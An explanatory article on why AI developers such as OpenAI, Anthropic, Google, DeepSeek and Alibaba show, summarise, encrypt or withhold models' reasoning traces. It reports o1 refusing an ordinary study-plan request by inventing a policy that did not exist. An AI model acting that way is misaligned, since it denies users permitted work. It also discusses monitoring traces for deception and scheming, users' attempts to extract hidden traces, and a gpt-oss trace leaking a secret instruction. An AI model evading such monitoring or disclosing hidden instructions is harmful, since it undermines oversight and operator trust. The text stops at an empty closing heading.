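# Why AI developers differ on showing a model's reasoning: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the open-weight developers

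## What is a reasoning trace, and in what forms can a developer disclose it?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Developers differ on how much of the trace they let users read. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, release it in full. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, return a summary at most. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and was the first of these companies to hide its traces, does the same for the models it runs on its own servers. It also publishes models called gpt-oss that anyone can download, and users can read their traces in full.

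A small problem is enough to show what each choice means in practice. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use Claude, takes as its sample question the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. Euclid's method is to divide the larger number by the smaller, keep the remainder, and repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over:

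1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last remainder above zero, 21, is the answer. A reasoning model given this question writes something like these three lines, often with detours, before it replies. It writes all of this in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. The tokens in the trace are called reasoning tokens, and developers bill for them as output whether or not the customer can read them.

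### How training produces long traces

Older language models also wrote intermediate steps if the prompt asked for them. Reasoning models do it because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a reward makes the successful attempts more likely in future. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this way. DeepSeek started with a general language model and gave it a short template with instructions to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It then trained the model on problems whose answers a program can check.

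The preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), specifies the reward. The model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned one reward if its final answer was correct (a match with the known result in mathematics, passed test cases in programming) and another, of equal weight, if it used the tags properly. Nothing in the reward depended on what the trace contained. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the others at the same question, by the formula

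A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

where r is the attempt's own reward. Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts at the divisor problem end in 21, that 4 do not, and that all 16 use the tags properly. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt gets a value of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training raises the probability of the text in the right attempts, working included, and lowers that of the wrong ones.

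Over 10,400 training steps, the model's average score on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, with hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning, although no rule rewarded length. This is probably because attempts that include checking and backtracking succeed more often on hard problems, so training reinforces them and responses get longer. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth solely to the model's own adaptation. This slightly overstates the case, since the preprint also reports that the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, and that both accuracy and length jumped at that point.

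A reward of this kind does not train the model to write for a reader. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to follow and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added examples of conversational reasoning and a reward for the share of words in the target language. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward made the traces more readable but slightly reduced performance.

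### Ordinary text between markers

Reasoning traces "really are just text", the programmer Armin Ronacher writes in his blog post *What Is Reasoning* (2026). OpenAI's specification of harmony, the format in which the gpt-oss models write, illustrates this. The model first emits a marker that opens a channel named "analysis", then its reasoning, then markers that close this channel and open another named "final", then the answer. In the specification's sample, where the question is the sum of 2 and 2, the same token numbers (17, 659, 220, 17) encode "2 + 2" in both the trace and the answer. Only the markers differ from normal writing, and a simple program called a parser uses them to separate the trace from the answer.

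Hiding a trace therefore happens after the model has written it. The machine that runs the model always holds the full text, and whoever controls that machine decides how much of the text to share.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it writes. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Someone who runs it on their own computer sees every token it produces, and the original developer cannot intervene.

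Developers can also use readable text as training material. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, here mainly its reasoning traces. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models and released those too.

### The four forms of disclosure

The fullest form is the raw trace. DeepSeek's programming interface (API), through which a customer's software sends requests to the company's servers, returns it in a field of its own next to the answer, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents. For the divisor question a raw trace might read as follows. The text is an invented illustration, because Anthropic offers no setting that returns Claude's real one:

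> Need gcd(1071, 462). Euclid. 2 × 462 = 924, and 1071 − 924 = 157. Wait, 924 + 157 is 1081, so the remainder is 147. Next, 462 − 441 = 21. And 147 = 7 × 21 exactly. So 21. Check by factors: 1071 = 3 × 3 × 7 × 17, 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, common part 3 × 7 = 21. Fine.

A reasoning summary is a shorter text made from the trace and shown in its place. In Anthropic's sample output, the summary for the divisor question names the Euclidean algorithm, lists the three divisions and ends with 21. A customer could not tell from it whether the trace contained a slip like the 157 above or a second check by factors. A separate model writes the summary, and the model answering the question never receives it. Summaries are easy to mistake for the trace itself because they often use the first person. One in OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, for a question about the capital of France, opens with "I'm looking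 at a straightforward question".

When a developer omits the reasoning, the response still records that the model reasoned but includes no readable reasoning text. Under this setting, the divisor request returns a thinking block with an empty text field, followed by the answer, 21. The customer can still learn from the token count how much reasoning took place. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* shows a reply to a request for a joke in which 128 of the 148 output tokens were reasoning and the summary is blank. When Claude skips reasoning on a simple request, Anthropic's API returns no thinking block, rather than an empty one.

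The last form is encrypted reasoning, a copy of the trace that the customer can store but not read. For the divisor question, it is a long string of letters, digits and symbols. Anthropic and Google call the field that holds it a signature, and OpenAI calls it encrypted content. Developers send it alongside the other restricted forms. *Gemini thinking*, Google's guide to reasoning in Gemini, says that every thought step has a signature but the summary is optional. Anthropic likewise sends the encrypted copy with either a summary or an empty field.

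### The encrypted round trip

Sending customers text that they cannot read makes sense when the model has to use a tool that runs on the customer's side, such as a search engine, a weather service or a calculator.

A language model's only memory of earlier requests is the text that the server gives it. When the model calls a tool, it stops partway through its response. The customer's software runs the tool and sends the result in a new request, and the model continues from there. If the trace is missing from that request, the model has the question, its own call and the result, but not the reasoning that led to the call.

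Suppose that the customer's software offers a calculator and asks for the divisor of 1071 and 462. The exchange then runs like this:

1. The model writes a trace in which it settles on Euclid's method, and ends with a call to the calculator for the remainder of 1071 divided by 462.
2. The server encrypts the trace and returns the unreadable string together with the call.
3. The customer's software stores the string, runs the calculator and gets 147.
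4. The software sends a second request with the original question, the string exactly as it arrived, the call and the result.
5. The server decrypts the string and restores the trace to the model's input. The model continues with 462 = 3 × 147 + 21 and finishes the problem.

For organisations that forbid it to keep their data, OpenAI decrypts the string in memory, never writes the contents to disk and discards them after generating the next response. It encrypts any new reasoning and returns that too. Other customers can let the server store the trace between requests and send back its identifier instead. Google also offers both options.

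It is less certain how much returning the trace helps. In its own test of o3 and o4-mini, models now several generations old, OpenAI reported an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, when requests included the earlier reasoning. Anthropic gives no figure but requires thinking blocks to be returned while a response with tool calls is under way.

DeepSeek has the same requirement even though it shows the trace in plain text, so the requirement does not arise from secrecy. A customer whose software uses tools must send the earlier reasoning back, or the API returns an error. In DeepSeek's sample conversation about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, the model first plans to find the date and then call the weather function, and the customer's software sends that reasoning back along with the date. Encryption meets the same technical need while keeping the text unreadable,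 and it also protects the trace against editing. Anthropic's servers use the signature to verify that Claude generated the block, and they ignore anything a customer types into the empty text field.

A customer who moves a conversation to another model may lose the copied reasoning, because only certain models can read each other's blocks. On their newest models, Anthropic and OpenAI also check whether the conversation before the block has changed. If it has, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning, and Anthropic's may reject the whole request.

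### Who receives the text, on what terms, and whether the model keeps it

The form of disclosure only partly determines what customers read, so two developers can both "show summaries" and still give their customers very different text.

A developer can disclose different amounts of a trace to different recipients. A chat user, who types into an app, sees what the app's maker chooses to display. An API customer, a programmer who builds software on the model, receives the fields that the server returns. A large customer may have its own contract terms, and a developer may share traces only with an outside evaluator, such as a research group that tests models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that those who run or build on the model receive the raw trace, and asks them to show chat users a summary instead. A single response can contain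 both texts. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* says that companies hosting gpt-oss for others should also return the raw trace to programmers, so that they can send it back to the model with the result of a tool call.

Defaults matter too, because many customers never change a setting. Google and OpenAI return only the answer unless a programmer requests a summary of the reasoning, and so does Anthropic on its recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5. For its latest models, OpenAI may also require the customer's organisation to verify its identity before it can get summaries. DeepSeek's API returns the raw trace by default.

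A model's access to its own earlier reasoning is a separate question from disclosure to the user. If the user, having received the answer 21, asks whether the model made any mistakes along the way, the model can check its trace only if it still has it. Otherwise, anything it writes about mistakes is a reconstruction from the finished answer. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 work without the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 family keeps it. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning available to Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, but removes it for older ones. DeepSeek's API ignores reasoning from an earlier turn if that turn involved no tool.

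The customer can therefore have access to a trace that the model lacks, or the reverse. When DeepSeek's customer asks the second question, they can still reread the whole divisor trace, but the model no longer has it. With Claude Opus 5.5 on its default settings, if the customer's software returns the encrypted copy, the model has the trace but the customer has never seen it.

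## Why did OpenAI hide o1's reasoning, and what does it show now?

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning trace, while API customers got no reasoning text. OpenAI has since made the summaries fuller and added them to the API. As of November 2026, it still does not return the raw traces of the models it hosts.

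### The reasons in the o1 announcement

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, explains why the company hides the "chain of thought", its term for the trace. The explanation is mostly about monitoring. If the trace is legible and faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer, OpenAI could read it for signs of problems, such as the model manipulating the user. OpenAI argues that this requires the model to be free to write its thoughts unaltered. The company therefore cannot train the trace to follow its policies or to please users, presumably because the model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. But without such training, the trace may contain things that OpenAI would not allow in an answer and did not want users to see.

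Monitoring is therefore an indirect reason for secrecy, since OpenAI can read a trace whether or not users can. It needs to hide the trace only because it leaves the text uncensored and does not want to publish it that way. Even then, it could have shown most traces and used a filter to withhold the bad ones. Filtering might be difficult, since a trace can contain a bad idea that the model later rejects, and the filter would have to find exactly the right part to cut. OpenAI does not discuss this option in the announcement.

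In the second paragraph, OpenAI lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace as factors in its decision, but it explains only the last.

OpenAI probably meant readability when it cited user experience. DeepSeek had to add training to make R1's traces easier to follow, and an OpenAI representative later described the raw traces of o3-mini, a successor to o1, as hard to understand. Poor readability is a good reason to show a summary by default, but OpenAI could still put the raw text behind a button, so it is a weak reason to withhold that text from someone who asks for it.

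In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published on the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train their models on reasoning that it had paid to develop. OpenAI's later statements support this reading, although they vary in how openly they mention competition. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says that it hides the trace because it may include unaligned content and "for competitive reasons". In its guide to the Responses API, with sample calls from May 2025, OpenAI gives programmers only one reason, safety.

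OpenAI also concedes in the announcement that the decision "has disadvantages", but does not list them. It says it partly makes up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

The o1 system card, a safety report from December 2024, includes a case that shows how this remedy can fail (OpenAI, 2024). In a test conversation, a user asks for a study plan, apparently for an application to a Chinese university. The trace refers to institutions' warnings to applicants against using AI to cheat, treats the request as "doping" and concludes that the model should not write the text. No such policy existed. The answer contains only an apology and a refusal. A user who could read the trace could see the mistake and rephrase the request, but the answer gives no reason for the refusal.

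OpenAI found this case with an early version of the monitoring it had proposed in September. It used GPT-4o, an older model, to look for deception in o1-preview's traces and answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. The monitor flagged 0.17% of the responses, and about half of those involved an invented policy. In a more recent article on reasoning models, OpenAI lists monitoring of the trace among its regular safety measures.

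OpenAI did not let everyone who tests its models for safety read o1's reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested o1 for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. Apollo had no access to the reasoning trace, so it had to prompt o1 for short summaries of its own reasoning. These are a poor substitute when testing whether the model is honest.

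### Warnings to users and objections from developers

OpenAI also discouraged users from asking the model for its trace. According to PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity*, OpenAI emailed some people who questioned o1-preview or o1-mini about its reasoning, telling them to stop and warning that they could lose access to the reasoning models for further violations. One user on X reported getting the warning whenever they used the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, got a warning inside ChatGPT after he told the model not to tell him anything about its reasoning trace.

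Goodside's prompt could hardly have exposed the trace, so OpenAI was probably reacting to the phrase rather than to what he wanted. These are reports from individual users, and the article mentions nobody who lost access. The warnings reveal little about OpenAI's motive, because a company would want to stop people from extracting the text whether it feared embarrassing content or copying.

Willison objected to the policy as someone who builds software on language models. He wanted to know how a model had evaluated his prompts, and he called the loss of those details "a big step backwards". He was also frustrated at paying for tokens he could not read. OpenAI advised customers to allow for around 25,000 reasoning tokens on prompts that benefit from the new models. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, a request that used all of them would cost $1.50 for the reasoning alone.

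ChatGPT users could still read the summaries, which were sometimes informative and could include a correction the model made along the way. In a crossword example by the business professor Ethan Mollick, which Willison reproduces, the summary shows the model finding that the first letters of 1 Across and 1 Down do not match and considering "CONS" in place of "LIES".

The o1 team answered developers' questions the day after the release, and the engineer Tibor Blaho compiled the replies. By his account, the team had no plans to reveal the trace to API customers or ChatGPT users, and did not guarantee that the summaries were faithful to the reasoning.

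### The fuller summaries of February 2025

DeepSeek released R1, which shows its whole reasoning trace, on 20 January 2025. On 6 February, OpenAI announced on X that it had updated the chain of thought ChatGPT displays for o3-mini, for both free and paying users. Paying users also got the update in o3-mini-high, which reasons for longer.

The new text was still a summary. "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer", the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post that appears in Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). Brown added that when OpenAI briefed people before o1-preview came out, watching the chain of thought live was usually what convinced them that the model mattered. So OpenAI had seen how much people valued the reasoning before it decided to withhold the raw text from the public.

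In *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025), an OpenAI representative said that the raw trace would remain hidden. After the model had reasoned, a further step would simplify overly complicated explanations, remove unsafe content and translate the result into the user's language. The representative said that this would give users "more clarity and confidence" in the model's responses.

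OpenAI has used separate models to write its reasoning summaries since o1. It trained o1's summariser to avoid disallowed content, then tested it on requests that a model should refuse. In 0.06% of cases, the summary contained disallowed content that the answer did not. This indicates that the summariser rarely added harmful material of its own, but the figure does not measure how much harmful material the raw traces contained, and the case for hiding them depends on that amount.

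Later summarisers varied. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* says that a second o3-mini, with its own instructions, summarised the reasoning for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives the summariser for those two models a safety score of 0.95, where 1 would mean that none of its output broke OpenAI's policy. The 0.06% reported for o1 leaves out every case in which the answer was also harmful, so the later result is not necessarily worse.

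The change made a practical difference. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes giving o3-mini a messy file of stock prices and asking what a portfolio would be worth after investing $140 a month across seven large technology companies. The new summary showed how the model decided which stocks belonged to the group, which to ignore, how to divide the money and where to find each month's price.

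His earlier experiments suggest why R1 put pressure on OpenAI. He had found o1 slightly better than R1 at handling noisy data from the web, but hard to correct when it failed. When one test failed, R1's trace showed him that the fault was in the component that fetched the data, not in the model. For the same kind of failure, o1 gave him a wrong answer and a vague account of its reasoning. He concluded that R1 was the better model for real applications. If many customers agreed, OpenAI risked losing business to a model no more capable than its own.

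The 17-day gap is only weak evidence for this explanation, since o3-mini was new and OpenAI may have planned better summaries for it anyway. OpenAI never named DeepSeek as the cause in its statements about the update.

A remark by Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, is stronger evidence because he made it before the update. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, he wrote that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation", but that people, at least power users, wanted to see it, and that OpenAI would find a way to balance the two. In the same session, according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*, chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged DeepSeek's rapid progress and said OpenAI's lead would be smaller than in previous years.

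R1 therefore probably explains at least part of why OpenAI expanded the summaries when it did. Once a rival showed its traces, hiding OpenAI's was more likely to put off customers. But OpenAI still had reason not to publish them, because rivals might train on them. Fuller summaries were a natural compromise, and OpenAI continued to withhold the raw text, as the o1 team had said it would.

### Summaries in the API

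API customers had to wait longer for reasoning summaries. OpenAI's *Dev Digest* for May 2025, eight months after o1-preview, lists them among the new features of the Responses API, the company's newer interface for programmers. OpenAI added encrypted reasoning at the same time, which gave customers a copy of the trace that they could not read. OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* presents these features as improvements in reliability, visibility and privacy.

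A programmer who requests a summary can set its level of detail to "concise", "detailed" or "auto", which selects the most detailed summary the model supports. The supported settings vary by model. For example, o4-mini supports detailed summaries, while OpenAI's model for operating a computer supports concise ones. For most reasoning models, "auto" currently gives the same result as "detailed".

OpenAI requires organisations to verify their identity before they can get summaries from its latest models, and staff on its developer forum have told customers that summaries do not work without verification. In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI says the check is for safe deployment but does not explain what danger a summary poses. The check would help OpenAI trace anyone collecting summaries in bulk to train a model, but it would also help against other misuse, so it is hard to infer the company's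 motive from the rule.

Even a verified customer who asks for a summary may not get one. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one customer reports an o3 response in August 2025 that contained 12 empty summaries. Two others describe using GPT-5. One received summaries at least half the time, and the other, whose software called a tool in nearly every exchange, received none. These reports come from people who had run into the problem, so they do not show how common it was.

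OpenAI staff confirmed the omissions in the thread. One employee described them as "known and expected" for o3 and o3-pro under some conditions, particularly when the request offers the model tools. OpenAI had improved the summaries for GPT-5 and planned to do the same for the older models. In the meantime, the employee advised customers to leave the tools setting out of the request, since even an empty list of tools could cause the problem. When a customer later reported blank summaries from GPT-5.2, staff again said occasional omissions were expected.

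That advice is of little use to customers whose software depends on tools, the same customers OpenAI had encouraged to use summaries. Its guide to the Responses API suggests that summaries let users follow the reasoning behind each call in a conversation with several tool calls, without waiting for the final answer. The customer with the 12 blanks wanted summaries for a similar reason. He was building a product for people who were often sceptical of AI, and he hoped that showing them the steps and sources would earn their trust. Another participant in the thread saw no point in summaries and always turned them off.

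### The policy in November 2026

In the November 2026 version of its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work. As with o1, the API does not return the model's reasoning text, and customers can read at most a summary.

Most of the changes affect the model's own access to its reasoning. On supported models, a customer can now choose whether the model is given its reasoning from the whole conversation or only from the current turn. Either way, OpenAI does not return the text of the stored reasoning, which it calls "opaque".

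In May 2025, customers who did not let OpenAI store their conversations had to request an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. The API now includes it by default, which saves programmers a step but doesn't let them read any more of the reasoning.

OpenAI also limits where the reasoning can be used. The three versions of GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, can use each other's reasoning, but not reasoning from GPT-5.5, which belongs to a different family. Within a family, reasoning carries over to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. The API also removes reasoning that a customer passes to another organisation.

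OpenAI describes the removals as "one of our safeguards against distillation", though incompatibility between models might also account for some of these limits. OpenAI does not explain how the removals work, but they are probably meant to stop a customer from giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model that is easier to trick into writing it out in plain text. The ban on moves to a less capable model fits this explanation well, because there is no obvious technical reason for reasoning to carry over in only one direction.

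With GPT-6.2, OpenAI added two more checks. The API drops the reasoning if the customer has edited or inserted anything before it in the conversation, or if the label that identifies the end user has changed. Customers can still add new messages after the reasoning without losing it. A programmer can trigger the first check by accident, for instance by rewriting an old tool result, and the model then continues without the reasoning that came after that result. A field in the API's response shows which check removed the reasoning.

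## Why do DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss disclose the full trace?

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot hide the trace from people who run the model themselves. This explains much of the difference between OpenAI's hosted models and the open ones. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also show traces in services they host, where they could hide them, so they must have had other reasons too.

### What publishing the weights forces

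When someone runs a downloaded Qwen3 model on their own machine, Alibaba cannot replace the trace with a summary because it takes no part in the exchange. The forum thread *Deployment example for a qwen3 model with hybrid thinking* shows how to start a private server with one command using vLLM, a program for running language models. The command names the model and the parser that will separate its reasoning from its answer. The sample request goes to "localhost", the user's own machine, with "EMPTY" where a paid service would expect a customer's key.

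The parser only sorts text that the user already has. According to LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a guide to another program for running models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 both write their reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and put the answer after the closing tag. Some variants of R1 leave out the opening tag, but R1 always reasons first, so a parser can treat everything before the closing tag as reasoning. A user who runs the model without a parser gets the tags, reasoning and answer as one piece of text.

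A developer could avoid disclosing the full trace only by keeping the weights of its reasoning models private, or by training a model whose reasoning is not readable text. After releasing the weights, it could still show a summary or nothing in its own chat app and API. Its licence could also forbid people to train other models on the traces, even though they are free to read them.

These decisions matter because few people can run the largest models themselves. R1 has about 660 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most of its users rely on a company's servers, which need not be DeepSeek's. Alibaba Cloud's *深度思考* ("Deep thinking"), a guide for programmers, lists DeepSeek models that Alibaba runs itself and copies run by two other Chinese companies, SiliconFlow and Kuaishou. The API returns the reasoning from all of them.

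If DeepSeek hid the trace in its own API, customers who wanted it and rivals looking for training data could get it from another host. A developer that publishes a model's weights can still hide the trace on its own servers, but has much less reason to.

### DeepSeek's permission to copy

DeepSeek's API returned R1's full trace, in a field called reasoning_content, from the model's release in January 2025. DeepSeek told programmers in its API guide that they had access to the trace so that they could "view, display, and distill it". OpenAI's Kevin Weil gave distillation as the drawback of showing everything.

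DeepSeek had no technical need to send the trace at the time, and included it purely for customers to use. With its 2026 models, customers must send the earlier reasoning back when the model uses tools. The first R1 API did not support calls to a programmer's own functions, and it returned an error if a customer included old reasoning in a new request.

DeepSeek had previously used its own licence, but it published R1 under the MIT License, a short standard licence that allows commercial use with few conditions. DeepSeek explains in its press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, that non-standard licences may put an extra burden on developers, who have to work out what each one permits.

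DeepSeek also changed its user agreement to let customers train other models on text from its website or API, because the licence for the weights does not cover that text. DeepSeek announced in its release note that "API outputs can now be used for fine-tuning & distillation". This is the clearest sign that DeepSeek wanted people to copy R1's reasoning, because it could have published the weights without changing the agreement.

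DeepSeek also sold the traces cheaply. At R1's price of $2.19 per million output tokens, customers paid about 5 cents for 25,000 reasoning tokens that they could read and reuse. OpenAI charged $1.50 for the same number of hidden reasoning tokens from o1.

DeepSeek described all this as a contribution to the field. According to the press release in Geopolitechs, it permitted distillation to promote openness and sharing, and disclosed its training methods to encourage collaboration. On R1's download page, DeepSeek wrote that both the open model and the API would help researchers distil better small models. It had already used R1's outputs to train six of its own, and DeepSeek (2025) rated the 32- and 70-billion-parameter versions as equal to o1-mini.

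These statements come from marketing material, so they are limited evidence of motive. The policy also made commercial sense for a challenger. DeepSeek had no lead in reasoning models to protect, and each model that others built with R1's traces could add to the company's reputation. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models four months before R1 and probably had more to lose by helping rivals catch up.

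In 2026 DeepSeek's API still returns traces in the same field, including those of V4 Pro and V4 Flash, and reasoning is on by default. The Chinese edition of the guide, which by August 2026 uses the model name deepseek-flash, describes the same field. The current English guide no longer mentions distillation and presents the trace only as a way to improve accuracy. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek has changed its position, since customers receive the same text as before.

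### Qwen's closed models as a test

Alibaba is a better test than DeepSeek of how much open weights matter to disclosure, because it publishes the weights of some Qwen models and sells others only as a service. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so its case cannot show whether the weights make a difference. If open weights alone explained disclosure, Alibaba would have no reason to show the traces of its closed models, and it would have the usual reason to hide them from rivals.

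The English version of Alibaba Cloud's guide *Deep thinking* divides Qwen3 into an "open-source edition" and a "commercial edition", which includes the Max, Plus, Flash and Turbo series. The API returns the reasoning for both editions in a field called reasoning_content, the same name DeepSeek uses. It also does this for QwQ, an older line based on Qwen2.5 that always reasons before it answers.

Programmers can turn reasoning on or off in most Qwen3 models by setting enable_thinking to "true" or "false". When reasoning is on, the model writes a trace before it answers. When it is off, there is no trace to disclose, so the default setting affects how many customers see one. For Qwen3, Alibaba turned reasoning on by default in the open models that have this setting and off by default in the commercial ones.

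Alibaba changed this in later generations. In the 2026 version of its Chinese guide, Alibaba Cloud lists reasoning as on by default for the commercial versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, so customers who don't change the setting now receive the trace from these closed models as well. Alibaba still suggests turning reasoning off for everyday chat, where it adds delay and cost. In one sample, a commercial model called qwen-plus used 172 of its 221 output tokens to reason about the question "Who are you?".

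The policy also covers Max, Alibaba's top commercial series. Alibaba Cloud's *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond Its Limits* shows programmers how to turn on reasoning for a January 2026 version of Qwen3-Max. Alibaba's guide lists that version among the commercial models that return their reasoning.

Although a field with this name could contain a summary, the reasoning in Alibaba Cloud's sample from qwen-plus arrives too early to be one written by a second model. The sample prints the response piece by piece, with a running count of the tokens that the model has produced. The first piece of reasoning is the Chinese word for "hmm", at a count of 3. A comma follows at 4, "user" at 5 and "asks" at 6. The customer therefore receives each token almost as soon as the model writes it, when there is hardly any trace for a second model to summarise.

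Another check is to compare the length of the text with the number of reasoning tokens billed. Cloudflare's *Qwen 3.8 Max* includes responses from August 2026. In the response to a user who asks for the three laws of thermodynamics, the reasoning field contains about 70 words and the usage data lists 99 reasoning tokens. That is about what one would expect for the full text, since punctuation also uses tokens and longer words can take several. The style also looks raw. A model trained to write summaries for customers would be unlikely to produce a sentence like "Need likely mention there are four including zeroth?"

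The Qwen3.8 Max sample may not be from a closed model, because Cloudflare does not state whether the weights are available. The qwen-plus sample is from a closed model, and it alone shows that open weights do not fully explain Alibaba's policy.

Alibaba gives no reason for the policy in its guide. It may have found it convenient to serve all its models in one format, so that customers who build software on an open Qwen model can move to Max without rewriting the part that reads the reasoning. If so, the open models are still an indirect cause of disclosure. Or Alibaba may be responding to competition, since its customers can also get readable traces from DeepSeek. Either way, competitors might copy the reasoning of its strongest models, and Alibaba seems to accept that risk.

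### Other developers' hosted models

Alibaba's platform also offers models from Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai (GLM). For Kimi and MiniMax models, Alibaba Cloud distinguishes copies that it runs itself from copies that the developer runs. The developer-run copies are more informative here, because copies run by Alibaba are weak evidence of what the developer would choose to show.

| Developer | Model | Who runs it | Does the API return reasoning text? | Is reasoning on by default? |
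|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5, open-source edition | Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Max and Plus, commercial | Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | Yes | Yes, and customers cannot turn it off |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | Probably Alibaba | Yes | Yes |

Like DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax return reasoning from the copies of their models that they run themselves. For Kimi K2.6, the company running the model affects only whether reasoning is on by default. Moonshot turns it on, and Alibaba leaves it off. The entry for Z.ai is weaker evidence because Alibaba lists no copy that Z.ai runs.

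All the developers in the table are Chinese and compete for many of the same customers. Showing the trace may be a convention of that market as much as a result of publishing weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful comparison because OpenAI is American and hides the traces of its other models.

### How gpt-oss separates programmers from chat users

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence. The larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, so many more people can run them than can run R1. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), lists the full chain of thought among the models' features.

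The gpt-oss models' harmony format puts reasoning in an "analysis" channel, answers in a "final" channel, and calls to functions supplied by the programmer in a "commentary" channel. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the channels indicate each message's "intended visibility". An app's software can use these labels to hide the reasoning from its users, but whoever runs the model can read every channel.

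Programmers need the analysis text because gpt-oss can use tools partway through its reasoning. In an example from the announcement, a user asks the larger model how many "experts", or specialised sub-networks, it has in each layer. The model searches the web, finds nothing useful and makes 27 more browsing calls before answering that it has 128. It can build on its earlier searches only if the software keeps passing its reasoning back to it, so OpenAI wants hosts to give programmers the raw trace. After the model gives its final answer, the software should remove the old analysis from the conversation.

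OpenAI deliberately left the traces unpolished. It says in the model card that it put no "direct optimization pressure" on the reasoning of either model, to keep it useful for monitoring. It hopes that developers will build systems to monitor the traces and that researchers will study how well that monitoring works. Rewarding good answers still shapes the reasoning indirectly, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

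As a result, the model may follow an instruction in its answer but break it in its reasoning. OpenAI demonstrates this with a model told never to say the word "5" in any form. Asked to count to 5, it answers "1, 2, 3, 4" and then "about 4.9". The user then asks what "chive" becomes if "f" replaces "ch". The answer again avoids the word, but the trace contains "five" several times and the full text of the secret instruction.

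An app that displayed this trace would reveal the rule to the user. OpenAI warns about such leaks and about harmful content in its guidance on raw reasoning, so it asks chat apps to show a summary instead, written by a model that also blocks harmful material.

The qwen-plus samples suggest that the concern extends beyond OpenAI's models. One sample trace in Alibaba Cloud's English guide refers to "guidelines" to maintain a human-like persona. No guidelines appear in the sample request or the answer. The model may have learned the rule in training or made it up. Either way, a company might not want its customers to read it.

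OpenAI's own APIs had no place for the raw trace, so it added a field for it to the format of its Responses API. OpenAI had published no format for reasoning in its older Chat Completions API, because its hosted models would not offer the feature "for the time being". It asked hosts to copy the convention of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. Under that convention, the API returns the raw reasoning unless the programmer asks it not to.

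OpenAI cannot make app developers follow its advice about chat users, and other companies advise the opposite. *Deep Thinking*, a guide from Tencent's app-building platform CloudBase, describes the reasoning of the model Hy3 as text to display to the user in a collapsible section. Tencent says the purpose is to help people understand how the model reasons.

### Opposite choices at one company

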